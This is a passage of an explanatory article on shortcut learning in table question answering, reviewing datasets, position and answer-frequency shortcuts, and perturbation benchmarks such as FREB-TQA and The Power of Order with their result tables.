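# Shortcut learning in table question answering and how to reduce it

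## Table question answering and shortcut learning

Table question answering is the task of answering a question in ordinary language from a table, sometimes with accompanying text. It is used in fields such as finance and medicine. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 277 papers, divides the questions into retrieval questions, which only require finding the right cell, and reasoning questions, which require a further step such as a comparison or a calculation.

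A model can score well on questions about tables without using the table as the question requires. It may instead rely on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer, such as the column where answers usually appear. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, or a spurious correlation. Shortcut learning is the tendency to pick up these cues during training.

### Tables, questions and systems

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothetical Training for Robust Machine Reading Comprehension of Tabular Context*, illustrate the task with a small financial table:

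| In dollars | 2019 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 34,298 | 37,566 |
| Total costs | 4,550 | 6,240 |
| Net profit | 29,748 | 31,326 |

"What was the revenue in 2018?" is a lookup question, and its answer, 37,566, is in a single cell. "In which year was the net profit larger?" is a comparison question. Its answer, 2018, is a column heading, and finding it requires comparing two cells in the bottom row.

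A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so most systems first linearise the table, which means writing it out as one line of text, usually row by row:

`In dollars | 2019 | 2018 || Total revenue | 34,298 | 37,566 || Total costs | 4,550 | 6,240 || Net profit | 29,748 | 31,326`

Eight other entries now stand between "2018" and the profit for 2018. Only the separators and the order of the entries connect the two. Zhou and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which models located a cell by counting separators. A permutation (a reordering of rows or columns) leaves the table's information unchanged but produces a different line of text.

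Much of the research draws on two datasets, TAT-QA and WikiTableQuestions. *TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) presents 16,552 questions about 2,757 contexts from 182 financial reports, where a context is a table with at least two related paragraphs. Annotators with a background in finance wrote the questions, and about 42% require arithmetic. WikiTableQuestions, introduced in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015), is older and covers general knowledge. Crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia tables, and Pasupat and Liang kept the 22,033 questions, on 2,108 tables, for which at least two workers agreed on the answer.

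Some systems are models fine-tuned, or trained further, on table questions. TAGOP, which Zhu and colleagues published with TAT-QA, linearises the table by row and labels each token as part of the evidence or not. It then applies one of ten operators to the evidence, such as selecting a cell, counting or subtracting. *TAPAS* (2020) describes another such model, which answers by selecting cells or producing a number. A general language model can answer without fine-tuning when the user puts the linearised table and the question into the prompt. In a third approach, the system translates the question into a query or a short program and runs it on the table. Pasupat and Liang's system worked this way in 2015, and many current ones write Python or the database language SQL. According to Zhou and colleagues, systems without fine-tuning need no training data but take more time and more tokens per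 question, while fine-tuned models tend to lose accuracy outside the domain they trained on.

The usual scores are exact match (EM) and F1, both on a scale from 0 to 100. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a large dataset of questions about text passages, defines exact match as the percentage of predictions identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. For example, if the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model's answer is "monsoon trough", exact match is 0. F1 ignores articles, so the reference has four words. Both predicted words are in the reference, so precision is 2/2, and they make up half of it, so recall is 2/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67 out of 100. For numbers, TAT-QA's version of F1 gives full credit only if both the figure and its scale (thousand, million) are right, and none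 otherwise. In 2021, TAGOP reached an exact match of 50.1 and an F1 of 58.0 on the TAT-QA test questions, compared with 84.1 and 90.8 for human annotators.

### Three kinds of shortcut, and why test scores hide them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account, defining shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training data was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned location rather than shape. Both fitted the training data equally well, so the data did not favour the rule the researchers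 intended.

In table question answering, a shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. One such cue is the answer's position. Li and colleagues note that entries in the first column of complex financial tables are more likely to be the answer. A plausible reason is that reports often print the latest year first and analysts ask about it most.

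Models can also exploit the frequency of certain answer values. In TAT-QA the most common answers to "which year" questions are 2019, 2018 and 2017, so a model can do fairly well by favouring those years whatever the table contains. The skew arises because Zhu and colleagues downloaded reports released within the previous two years. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that arise from sampling, like this one, from those that already exist in the world. The convention of printing the latest year first would belong to the second kind, and collecting more reports would not remove it.

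The remaining kind of shortcut is recalling facts from pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text. One WikiTableQuestions example asks in which year Greece held its last Summer Olympics. The table gives 2004, but a model that remembers this fact can answer without the table. Zhou and colleagues add that WikiTableQuestions itself may have entered the training data of current models, which would inflate their scores. Rebalancing the columns or years in a dataset does not stop a model from using remembered facts, because it learned them outside the dataset.

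Ordinary test scores do not reveal any of this. Developers usually split one collection at random into training and test data. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) points out that the test data then share the biases of the training data. TAT-QA and WikiTableQuestions use different tables for training and testing, which stops a model from benefiting from having seen a particular table, but an unseen financial report still tends to have its latest year on the left.

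A model that relies on a shortcut can get the same score as one that compares the numbers in a table. Suppose a test has 100 questions about tables with two year columns, and the answer is in the leftmost year column for 70 of them. A rule that always picks that column without reading the numbers scores 70, and so does a model that compares the numbers but gets 30 questions wrong. If every table is then edited so that the answer moves to the other column, the rule gets those 70 questions wrong and the other 30 right. Its score falls to 30, and it answers no question correctly both before and after the edit. The model that compares the numbers should still score about 70.

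Li and colleagues found that TAGOP, trained on ordinary TAT-QA questions, had an F1 of 74.9 on their validation questions and 40.0 on questions whose tables they had edited to change the answer. The two sets do not contain the same questions, so shortcuts may not explain the whole difference.

### Earlier evidence from questions about text

Researchers studied position shortcuts in text before they studied them in tables. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model at the time, on only the 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions whose answer was in the first sentence of the passage. Its F1 on the normal development set was 37.48. BERT trained on a random sample of the same size scored 85.06, so the size of the training set did not cause the low score. The model trained only on first-sentence answers scored 85.81 when the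 answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 when it was anywhere else.

Shuffling the sentences of the training passages brought F1 back to 81.90, but it also destroyed the text as a connected passage. Ko and colleagues preferred to change the training objective. They built a second predictor that uses position alone and combined the two during training:

combined probability of word *i* = softmax(log *p*ᵢ + *g* · log *b*ᵢ)

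Here *p*ᵢ is the model's own probability that the answer starts (or ends) at word *i*, *b*ᵢ comes from the position-only predictor, *g* is a weight the model learns to set for each example, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that sum to one. Since *b* accounts for everything that position can predict, the model lowers its error mainly by learning what else marks the answer. At test time, only *p* is used. The method raised F1 from 37.48 to 81.64, but only to 42.24 when *g* was fixed at 1. It works only for a cue that someone has already identified and can write down as *b*.

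The training set in this experiment was an extreme case. BERT trained on all of SQuAD did almost equally well on answers in the first sentence (88.68) and answers elsewhere (88.61), although about a third of the training answers were in the first sentence. This moderate skew therefore did not produce a measurable position shortcut.

In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) examined how strong the skew must be. They compared three shortcuts in text: taking the answer from the first sentence, taking it from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, and picking the only name of the right type, such as the only person. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on questions that all three shortcuts could solve, then tested them on questions where only one worked. Throughout training, the models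 scored highest on questions where the position shortcut worked, and those scores rose steeply within the first several hundred steps. Scores on questions solvable by the other two shortcuts also rose somewhat, so the models had learned a mixture.

Shinoda and colleagues then varied the share of counterexamples in training sets of 5,000 questions. Counterexamples are questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For answer position, BERT scored equally well on counterexamples and on questions that the shortcut solves when counterexamples made up 70% of the set. Two shortcuts in multiple-choice questions needed 80% and 90%. For word matching and type matching, almost no share closed the gap between the two groups, and Shinoda and colleagues concluded that changing the mix of data is not enough for those shortcuts. Raising the share of counterexamples beyond the balance point lowered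 scores on the questions that the shortcut solves. The 70% figure fits Ko and colleagues' result for the full SQuAD, where about 68% of the answers lie outside the first sentence.

Reaching such a share can require adding many counterexamples. If the figure applied to tables, which is uncertain, a training set with 70 answers in the leftmost year column and 30 elsewhere would need about 133 more.

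Both studies used small models fine-tuned on a single dataset, so their numbers do not describe current systems. Later work also found position effects in general language models, but in a different form. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) summarises research showing that models often use material in the middle of a long input poorly, that some favour the beginning and others the end, and that the effect varies with length and task. Scale helps a good deal. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) covers models from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters on multiple-choice and multi-document questions in five languages, and reports that frontier models such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 are markedly more robust. Neither task involves tables. For tables, Zhou and colleagues report that systems built on large language models have been more sensitive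 to shuffled rows and columns than pipeline systems, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct outputs, made models more robust than ordinary fine-tuning did.

### Two basic tests

To test whether a model relies on a shortcut, researchers make a controlled change, called a perturbation, and compare the answers before and after. They can change something that should not affect the answer, such as the order of the two year columns, and check that the answer stays the same, or change something that should affect it and check that the answer changes accordingly. A counterfactual table is one edited so that the same question has a new right answer. In Li and colleagues' example, raising the 2019 revenue from 34,298 to 38,298 lifts that year's net profit to 33,748 and makes 2019 the more profitable year.

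Different ways of answering "In which year was the net profit larger?" give these results:

| Way of answering | Original table (right answer 2018) | Year columns swapped (right answer 2018) | Counterfactual table (right answer 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the two profits | 2018 | 2018 | 2019 |
| Take the leftmost year | 2019 | 2018 | 2019 |
| Always answer 2018 | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 |
| Recall the company's results | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 |

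Swapping the columns exposes the position rule because its answer changes when it should not. The swap cannot detect a preference for a frequent year or a remembered fact, since neither depends on the layout. Those shortcuts show up only on the counterfactual table, where the answer should change but does not. The leftmost-year rule happens to be right on both altered tables, so a score on those tables alone can mislead. Answers on the original and altered tables therefore have to be compared question by question.

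The counterfactual test works only if the edited table is consistent. If an annotator raised the 2019 revenue and left the net profit at 29,748, the table would contradict itself. A model that correctly compared the two figures in the bottom row would answer 2018, which would be scored as wrong. To make a faithful counterfactual table, the annotator must also update every total, difference and percentage that depends on the edited cell. Hypothetical questions state the change as an assumption, so the table needs no editing.

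## Moving and deleting the answer cells: the FREB-TQA benchmark

*FREB-TQA* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2024) applied both kinds of perturbation on a large scale. It contains 8,590 questions and 75,205 altered instances, each of which pairs a question with a changed table. The questions come from WikiTableQuestions, TAT-QA, WikiSQL and SQA. Like WikiTableQuestions, WikiSQL and SQA also use Wikipedia tables. WikiSQL has simple questions, and SQA has sequences of linked questions.

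A model can answer "Who received the fewest votes?" wrongly because it read the wrong cells or because it compared the right cells badly. FREB-TQA therefore tests lookup questions and reasoning questions separately. It has 6,489 lookup questions, including 6,013 from WikiSQL, and 2,101 reasoning questions, with 1,562 from WikiTableQuestions and 539 from TAT-QA. The sorting is least certain for WikiTableQuestions, where Zhou and colleagues relied on word rules and a language model. When they checked 200 questions by hand, about 94% of those sorted as lookup and 83% of those sorted as reasoning were in the right group. They also removed questions containing words such as "first", "last" or "next", because the answers may depend on the order of the rows.

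FREB-TQA tests six systems. TAPEX and OmniTab are fine-tuned models that take in a linearised table and write the answer directly. TaPas is the cell-selecting model from 2020. Binder uses GPT-3.5 to translate the question into a query and runs it on the table. The other two are GPT-3.5 itself, with three worked examples in the prompt, and a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. All six are old, and current models are far stronger. The scores below show which shortcuts these systems had and how well the tests detect them, but not how often a current model fails.

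### Moving rows and columns

The lookup questions test whether a system finds the right cell wherever it stands. A program alters the table in ways that leave the right answer unchanged:

- It shuffles all the rows, or all the columns.
- It finds the row that contains the answer, takes it out and reinserts it at a random place in the top, middle or bottom third of the table. The other rows keep their order.
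- It moves the answer's column to the front or back half in the same way.
- It transposes the table, turning rows into columns.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the random changes with five different seeds. They report the change in exact match and a second measure, the variation percentage:

variation percentage = (correct-to-wrong + wrong-to-correct) / all instances

The second measure is needed because gains and losses can cancel out. When the rows of WikiSQL tables were shuffled, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.27 points, but its variation percentage was 10.37. Out of 10,000 questions, about 532 answers went from correct to wrong and 505 from wrong to correct, for a net loss of 27 and a total of 1,037 changes.

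The variation percentage leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. It also includes changes unrelated to the table, because a language model can answer an identical request differently the second time. FREB-TQA does not measure how often this happens. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) measures it for seven newer models on tasks such as classifying table rows. Changing only the presentation of the example rows in the prompt changed 14% of GPT-6 Luna's classifications, and sending the same request again changed a similar share. Part of GPT-3.5's 10.37% variation may also come from this inconsistency between identical requests.

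Averaged over the four datasets, exact match changed by these numbers of points:

| System | Rows shuffled | Columns shuffled | Answer row to top | Answer row to middle | Answer row to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | −2.0 | −3.4 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| OmniTab | −1.3 | −1.7 | +0.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| TaPas | −1.9 | −2.7 | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Binder | −1.9 | −3.8 | −2.7 | −3.1 | −3.5 |
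| GPT-3.5 | −1.1 | −5.1 | −1.8 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Llama 2 | −2.6 | −5.4 | −0.7 | −2.6 | −3.4 |

Every system did worse with the answer row at the bottom than at the top. On some datasets, moving the row to the top raised accuracy. Llama 2 gained 1.3 points on WikiTableQuestions and 1.0 on WikiSQL. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems have a positional bias and are likely to fail on long tables, where the answer can be far down.

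But the effect is small and varies across datasets. On WikiSQL, which supplies over 90% of the lookup questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy changed by +0.1, −1.0 and −0.2 points when the row moved to the top, middle and bottom. Most of the falls in the averages come from SQA and TAT-QA, which supply only 157 and 114 lookup questions. On TAT-QA, GPT-3.5 lost more with the row at the top (5.9 points) than at the bottom (3.8). Llama 2 shows the effect most clearly on WikiSQL, where its accuracy changed by +1.0, −1.2 and −1.9 points.

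Transposing the table reduced performance far more. TAPEX lost 55 points and TaPas 61, while GPT-3.5 lost 17, probably because its pretraining data included more varied tables. Fine-tuning on transposed tables recovered part of the loss. Later studies, including *The Power of Order* (2026), still find that row and column order affects newer models. However, *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that three newer models detected faulty rows more reliably near the end of a table.

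### The earlier RobuT benchmark

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had already shuffled rows and columns in *ROBUT*, a benchmark of 143,477 pairs of original and altered examples. Human annotators also renamed column headings, added and hid columns, and rephrased questions. The rephrased questions showed that fine-tuned models had learned a shortcut of associating "how many" with counting, and were likely to go wrong when the question began "what is the quantity of".

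Zhao and colleagues also noticed that answers in WikiTableQuestions often come from the first three or last two rows, perhaps because annotators tend to write questions about those rows. A model could learn this skew as a position shortcut, but if it learned exactly this skew, it should do well at both ends of the table. The skew therefore does not explain why accuracy in FREB-TQA is lower at the bottom than at the top.

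Shuffling the rows of WikiTableQuestions tables lowered TAPEX's accuracy by 11.2 points in RobuT, from 56.9 to 45.7, but by only 3.1 points on FREB-TQA's lookup questions from the same dataset. RobuT includes both lookup and reasoning questions, and excludes only those about absolute positions, such as which region is listed last. Some of its larger drop may therefore come from questions such as "which came next?", whose correct answer can change when the rows move.

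This also affects which systems appear robust. In RobuT, GPT-3 kept 90.2% of its correct answers after the rows were shuffled and TAPEX kept 71.7%, so Zhao and colleagues judged the large language model more robust. For lookup questions, which require only finding a cell, the FREB-TQA figures work out to about 92% for GPT-3.5 and 94% for TAPEX, so the large language model has no advantage there.

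Zhao and colleagues did not edit cell values, since this could change the answers and would take annotators longer. Their tests therefore do not detect when a model answers from remembered facts or picks a frequent answer. FREB-TQA tests for these shortcuts by deleting answer cells and editing values.

### Deleting the relevant cells or the whole table

For reasoning questions, Zhou and colleagues deleted the cells needed for the answer. In a separate test, they replaced the entire table with a single cell containing "None". A system that depends on the table should then stop giving the original answer. These are the exact match scores:

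| System | WikiTableQuestions: original | Relevant cells deleted | Table deleted | TAT-QA: original | Relevant cells deleted | Table deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | 52.26 | 9.57 | 8.84 | 9.65 | 5.38 | 3.53 |
| OmniTab | 58.12 | 12.55 | 7.76 | 10.02 | 6.12 | 3.90 |
| TaPas | 47.02 | 8.21 | 2.80 | – | – | – |
| Binder | 45.67 | 11.62 | 6.86 | 37.65 | 1.01 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.06 | 16.52 | 6.95 | 36.17 | 1.73 | 0 |
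| Llama 2 | 35.92 | 11.91 | 7.44 | – | – | – |

The dashes mark systems that scored below 4 on the original TAT-QA tables, too low for a useful comparison.

GPT-3.5's score of 16.52 is 39% of its original score, but it did not necessarily use a shortcut for 39% of its correct answers. Without any table it scored 6.95, or about 109 of the 1,562 questions, and those answers must come from memory, clues in the question or luck. The other 9.57 points depend on what was left in the table, some of which may be legitimate evidence. In the financial table from the previous section, deleting the two net profits leaves the revenue and costs for each year. Subtracting costs from revenue gives both profits, so a system could correctly answer 2018 without a shortcut.

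A language model had labeled the relevant cells in WikiTableQuestions, so Zhou and colleagues had three annotators examine 100 of the labels and judge whether deleting the labeled cells made the question impossible to answer. The annotators' agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so it is unclear how many of the questions should have become unanswerable.

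Some answers also survive by luck. A system choosing between two years will be right about half the time if the answers are evenly balanced. In *Adversarial TableQA*, Cho, Amplayo and colleagues (2018) found a similar problem in questions about baseball statistics. One model answered 32.4% of questions correctly but selected exactly the right cells for only 22.9%. Many answers in the dataset were 0, so a model could be right by accident.

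Cho and colleagues then edited values that did not affect the answer, so that 0 became less common. Accuracy fell from 64.4 to 62.6 for Pasupat and Liang's 2015 system and from 32.4 to 31.2 for the model that had picked so many wrong cells. The edits affected only 12% of the test questions, so if the other answers stayed the same, accuracy on the questions with edited tables fell by 15 and 10 points. A third model, which had also learned from labels marking the right cells, lost only 0.2 points overall.

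Remembered facts seem to matter more for Wikipedia tables than for financial reports. In *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. Without a table, the larger models averaged 6% on WikiTableQuestions and 1% on TAT-QA, compared with 36% and 33% with the tables. With only the answer removed from the WikiTableQuestions tables, they scored 7%, hardly more than with no table. For this test, Bhandari and colleagues used only questions whose answer appears in the table, whereas FREB-TQA's reasoning questions include counts and other answers that no single cell contains. This may be why GPT-3.5 gained more from the remaining cells.

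### The answer "2019"

On TAT-QA, Zhou and colleagues found that the answer was "2019" for every question that TAPEX and OmniTab still answered correctly after the relevant cells were deleted. These were about 29 of the 539 questions for TAPEX and 33 for OmniTab. The two models had answered only 52 and 54 correctly on the original tables.

The year 2019 is one of the most common answers in TAT-QA, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to favour it during fine-tuning. This explanation fits the scores of Binder and GPT-3.5, which were not fine-tuned and scored 0 on TAT-QA with no table. A position shortcut could also contribute, because deleting two profit figures may leave the headings in place, with 2019 on the left. But a position shortcut cannot explain how TAPEX answered 19 questions correctly and OmniTab 21 with no table. A later experiment, on models trained with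 hypothetical questions, directly tests the preference for frequent years.

### What a deletion test can establish

If a system gives the same answer after the answer cells are deleted, it can produce that answer without the evidence, but it may still use the evidence when it is available. Researchers have studied this distinction in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on only the second sentence of each pair do better than chance, so the datasets contain shortcuts. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that such a model labelled correctly and edited the context it had not seen so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input still used the context, despite the strong cue in the other sentence. *Measuring and Improving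 Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and reports mixed results, with some models trained on the full input relying on such cues.

A low score after deletion is also ambiguous, because exact match does not distinguish a refusal from an invented answer. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight recent models that could run code would recognize unanswerable questions. It removed necessary fields, values or files, or introduced contradictions, until the question had no supported answer. A model earned full credit for declining or asking for clarification with the right reason, and half credit for noticing the problem but answering anyway. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 24.21 out of 100. Models often substituted a plausible column or value and kept calculating. If the systems in FREB-TQA did the same, their low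 scores after deletion mean only that most of their invented answers were wrong.

A system's design can also lower its score. TaPas scored lowest on WikiTableQuestions after both deletions, which Zhou and colleagues took as evidence that it relies most on cell values. But TaPas answers by selecting cells or calculating from them, so it cannot return a name deleted from the table, even if its training would have led it to guess that name.

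### Position shortcuts in comparison questions

Many tables are sorted, for example by number of votes. The answer to "Who received the least votes?" is then often in the last row, and a system can learn to choose that row without comparing numbers. To look for this shortcut, Zhou and colleagues moved the relevant rows to random places and compared the variation percentage for WikiTableQuestions questions that require a comparison, with words such as "highest" or "least", and those that do not. Moving rows can affect a system's answers to any question, so they treated the gap between the two groups as the sign of a shortcut linked to the question.

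For TaPas, the variation percentage was 10.98 on comparison questions and 4.04 on the others, a gap of 6.94 points. The gap was 4.22 points for Llama 2 and 1.35 for OmniTab, but only 0.54 for TAPEX, 0.40 for Binder and 0.22 for GPT-3.5. Because every gap is above zero, Zhou and colleagues conclude that all six systems use such shortcuts.

The three smallest gaps do not support that conclusion. They are reported without margins of error, and in the lookup tests GPT-3.5's variation percentage on WikiTableQuestions typically varied by one or two points between random seeds. GPT-3.5 was unstable on both groups, at 16.62 and 16.40, which suggests that it is sensitive to row order in general. The gap for TaPas is large enough to take seriously, although comparison questions may also be harder, which could make their answers less stable. The result is compatible with TaPas's low scores after deletion,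 since a model can need the cells to be present and still choose among them by position.

### Changing the values

The remaining test changes the values themselves, for 2,006 of the reasoning questions. Annotators first cut each table down to the cells that the question needs, which also makes contradictions less likely because it removes most totals and other dependent figures. They then changed one or two values, once so that the answer changed and once so that it did not. In one example, the answer is Olsson, who has the fewest votes with 4, while Leslie has 15. Raising Olsson's votes to 361 changes the answer to Leslie, but raising Leslie's to 1,500 does not change it. Two people who had not made the edits answered a sample of 200 altered questions and matched the expected answer 92.5% and 93.5% of the time. Most of their errors were missing minus signs.

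Shortening the tables raised GPT-3.5's score on WikiTableQuestions from 38.91 to 51.70 before any values were changed. Some of its errors on full tables therefore come from the tables' length rather than from relying on a shortcut.

On the shortened WikiTableQuestions tables, variation percentages ranged from 3.81 (TaPas) to 8.78 (GPT-3.5) when edits preserved the answer, and from 14.56 (Binder) to 32.45 (Llama 2) when edits changed it. Systems that sometimes repeat the old answer would show this increase, but the measure does not distinguish repeating the old answer from making a new mistake.

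The figures set an upper limit on how often the systems failed to follow the new values. GPT-3.5 answered 51.70% of the questions correctly before the edit, and its variation percentage was 23.20. Even if every change was from a correct answer to a wrong one, it still answered 28.50% of the questions correctly both before and after the edit, which is at least 55% of its original correct answers. The same calculation gives at least 71% for Binder, 66% for TaPas, 52% for OmniTab and 38% for TAPEX. For Llama 2 the minimum is only 4%, so the result does not show whether it followed the new values at all. These minimums are better evidence than the deletion scores, because a system that ignored the table could rarely be right both times.

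In their 2025 survey, Zhou and colleagues read the benchmark as showing that pipeline systems, such as Binder and TaPas, cope best with changes in values and positions. The WikiTableQuestions results support this for values, but when the rows or columns were shuffled, OmniTab's score fell less than that of either system. Binder's query runs on whatever numbers the table contains, so it automatically uses an edited figure. But Binder still depends on GPT-3.5 to write the right query from the linearised table, and its score fell by 3.8 points when the columns were shuffled.

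## Reordering rows and columns: tests on large language models

FREB-TQA shuffled rows and columns at random, which tests a model on typical rearrangements of a table but can miss a rare order that makes it fail. *The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched for the order that most harms a model's answer and compared it with random orders.

### Searching for the most harmful order

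The search keeps the header row first and allows any order of the columns and the remaining rows. A table with eight columns and eight rows below the header has 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion, possible orders. Adding one row and one column raises the number to about 130 billion, so trying every order is impractical.

Dong and colleagues therefore search over "soft" orderings, which can split a row between places, for example 70% in first place and 30% in second. These shares can change gradually, so the search can follow the gradient, the direction of change that most increases the model's error on the known right answer. A penalty discourages orderings that leave rows spread over several places, and the program finally rounds the result to the nearest ordering that puts each row in exactly one place. It treats columns the same way.

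The search tests for the worst case, though it may miss the most harmful order. It requires access to the model's internal calculations, and the main version also requires the right answer. A variant that instead looks for the biggest change from the model's original answer did almost as much harm. The search gives little indication of how often a model fails on tables that people happen to arrange differently.

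The test questions come from WikiTableQuestions, TAT-QA and FeTaQA, which asks for longer answers about Wikipedia tables. Gemini 2.5 acted as the judge, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 for agreement with the reference. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o also took the test, but only with methods that need no gradients. In the results below, a random order rearranges both rows and columns:

| Model | Original | Rows reversed | Columns reversed | One random order | Strongest of 20 random orders | Gradient search |
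|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WikiTableQuestions** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.65 | – |
| **TAT-QA** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
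| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 | – |

The gradient search lowered scores the most, but a single random order already caused most of the loss. On TAT-QA, a random order lowered Llama's score by 0.21, and the search lowered the score by another 0.08. The effect was often smaller on FeTaQA, where a random order lowered GPT-4o's score only from 0.94 to 0.90.

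For the two open models, scores under the strongest of 20 random orders were barely lower than under one random order. This is surprising if "strongest" means the order with the lowest score for each question. If different questions failed under different orders, picking the worst of 20 would lower the score much further. The small gap suggests that the same questions fail under almost any new order, and that something about the original order helps. The original order may keep related rows together, or the model may have seen the table in that order during pretraining.

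### Does reordering preserve the meaning?

The test assumes that reordering leaves the right answer unchanged, so Dong and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, removed questions whose answers depend on the order. Their filter, a keyword search followed by a human check, removed 3.0% of the questions in WikiTableQuestions, 0.6% in FeTaQA and none in TAT-QA.

The filter looks at how a question refers to the order, but in a financial table the rows themselves can depend on it. Consider this example:

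| In thousands | 2019 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | | |
| Products | 120 | 100 |
| Services | 80 | 70 |
| Cost of revenue | | |
| Products | 60 | 55 |
| Services | 50 | 45 |

In the original row order, the answer to "What was the revenue from products in 2019?" is 120. After the rows are shuffled, nothing shows which of the two "Products" rows belongs to revenue, so a careful human reader could only guess. A "Total" row has the same problem when it no longer follows the items it adds up.

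Moving columns can also destroy information. Some reports print "2019" once above two columns, "Amount" and "% of revenue", so the second column has a blank in the top row. After the columns are shuffled, nothing connects that column to 2019. Shuffling rows may also move "Amount" and "% of revenue" into the data, because the test keeps only the top row in place.

Dong and colleagues don't report how many such tables there are, but their results limit how much of the loss the lost row sections can explain. Llama's score on TAT-QA fell from 0.49 to 0.43 when the search could move only rows, and to 0.28 when it could move only columns. Shuffled sections therefore probably account for a small part of the loss on financial tables. Spanning headings could account for more, although the average TAT-QA table has only four columns, so there are few columns for a heading to span. Asking people to answer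 the same questions from the shuffled tables would show how many remain answerable.

### Low scores, a model as judge and repeated requests

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.46 on the original WikiTableQuestions tables. In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) measured an F1 of 0.80 for the same model on a sample from the same dataset. The two studies used different measures and prompts, but GPT-4o scored similarly in both, at 0.95 and 0.91. Llama's low score may therefore partly reflect how it wrote its answers.

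One published example supports this. The question asks which sports competition had the largest average match attendance, and the answer is the State of Origin series, with 62,202. On the original table, Llama answered correctly in a short paragraph, and the judge gave it 0.9. On the reordered table, it began copying out the table, with many errors, and its answer appears to break off at "62". The judge gave it 0.1. The second answer was worse, but the "62" may have been the start of the correct figure.

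The judge seems adequate. It did not see the table, so the table's order could not influence it directly, and its scores on 500 examples had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with human ratings. However, its average score is not a percentage of correct answers, since even a correct answer can receive 0.9. Weak models alone cannot explain the findings, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 started near the top of the scale and lost about as many points as the open models, or more.

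Other tests found much smaller effects. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gave 14 models tasks from ten datasets and presented each table in 35 versions, combining seven text formats, such as HTML and CSV, with five layouts: the original, rows swapped, columns swapped, rows and columns transposed, and empty rows added. Changing the layout shifted a model's overall score by 0.03 on average and did not consistently raise or lower it.

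GPT-4o's score of 0.91 on WikiTableQuestions is an average over all 35 versions. If it had scored 0.78 on each of the three reordered layouts, as in Dong and colleagues' random test, the average could not have exceeded 0.87, even with perfect scores on the other two layouts. The prompts in this benchmark included a worked example, and the tests moved either rows or columns, which may have made the tests easier. Still, the results differ too much to treat a loss of 0.17 as typical for GPT-4o.

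As with FREB-TQA, there was also no check of how often the answer changes when the same request is repeated. This matters most when a test keeps the worst of many attempts. A model that randomly answers a question wrong in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues included this check in their October 2026 tests of typed decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers. For comparison, they also tested three general language models on 2,000 claims from TabFact, where the task is to decide whether a table supports a claim:

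| Model | Verdicts changed: same request again | Rows shuffled | Columns shuffled | Accuracy: original | Rows shuffled | Columns shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.5% | 18.5% | 19.9% | 79.0 | 75.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.7% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 82.5 | 82.4 | 81.7 |
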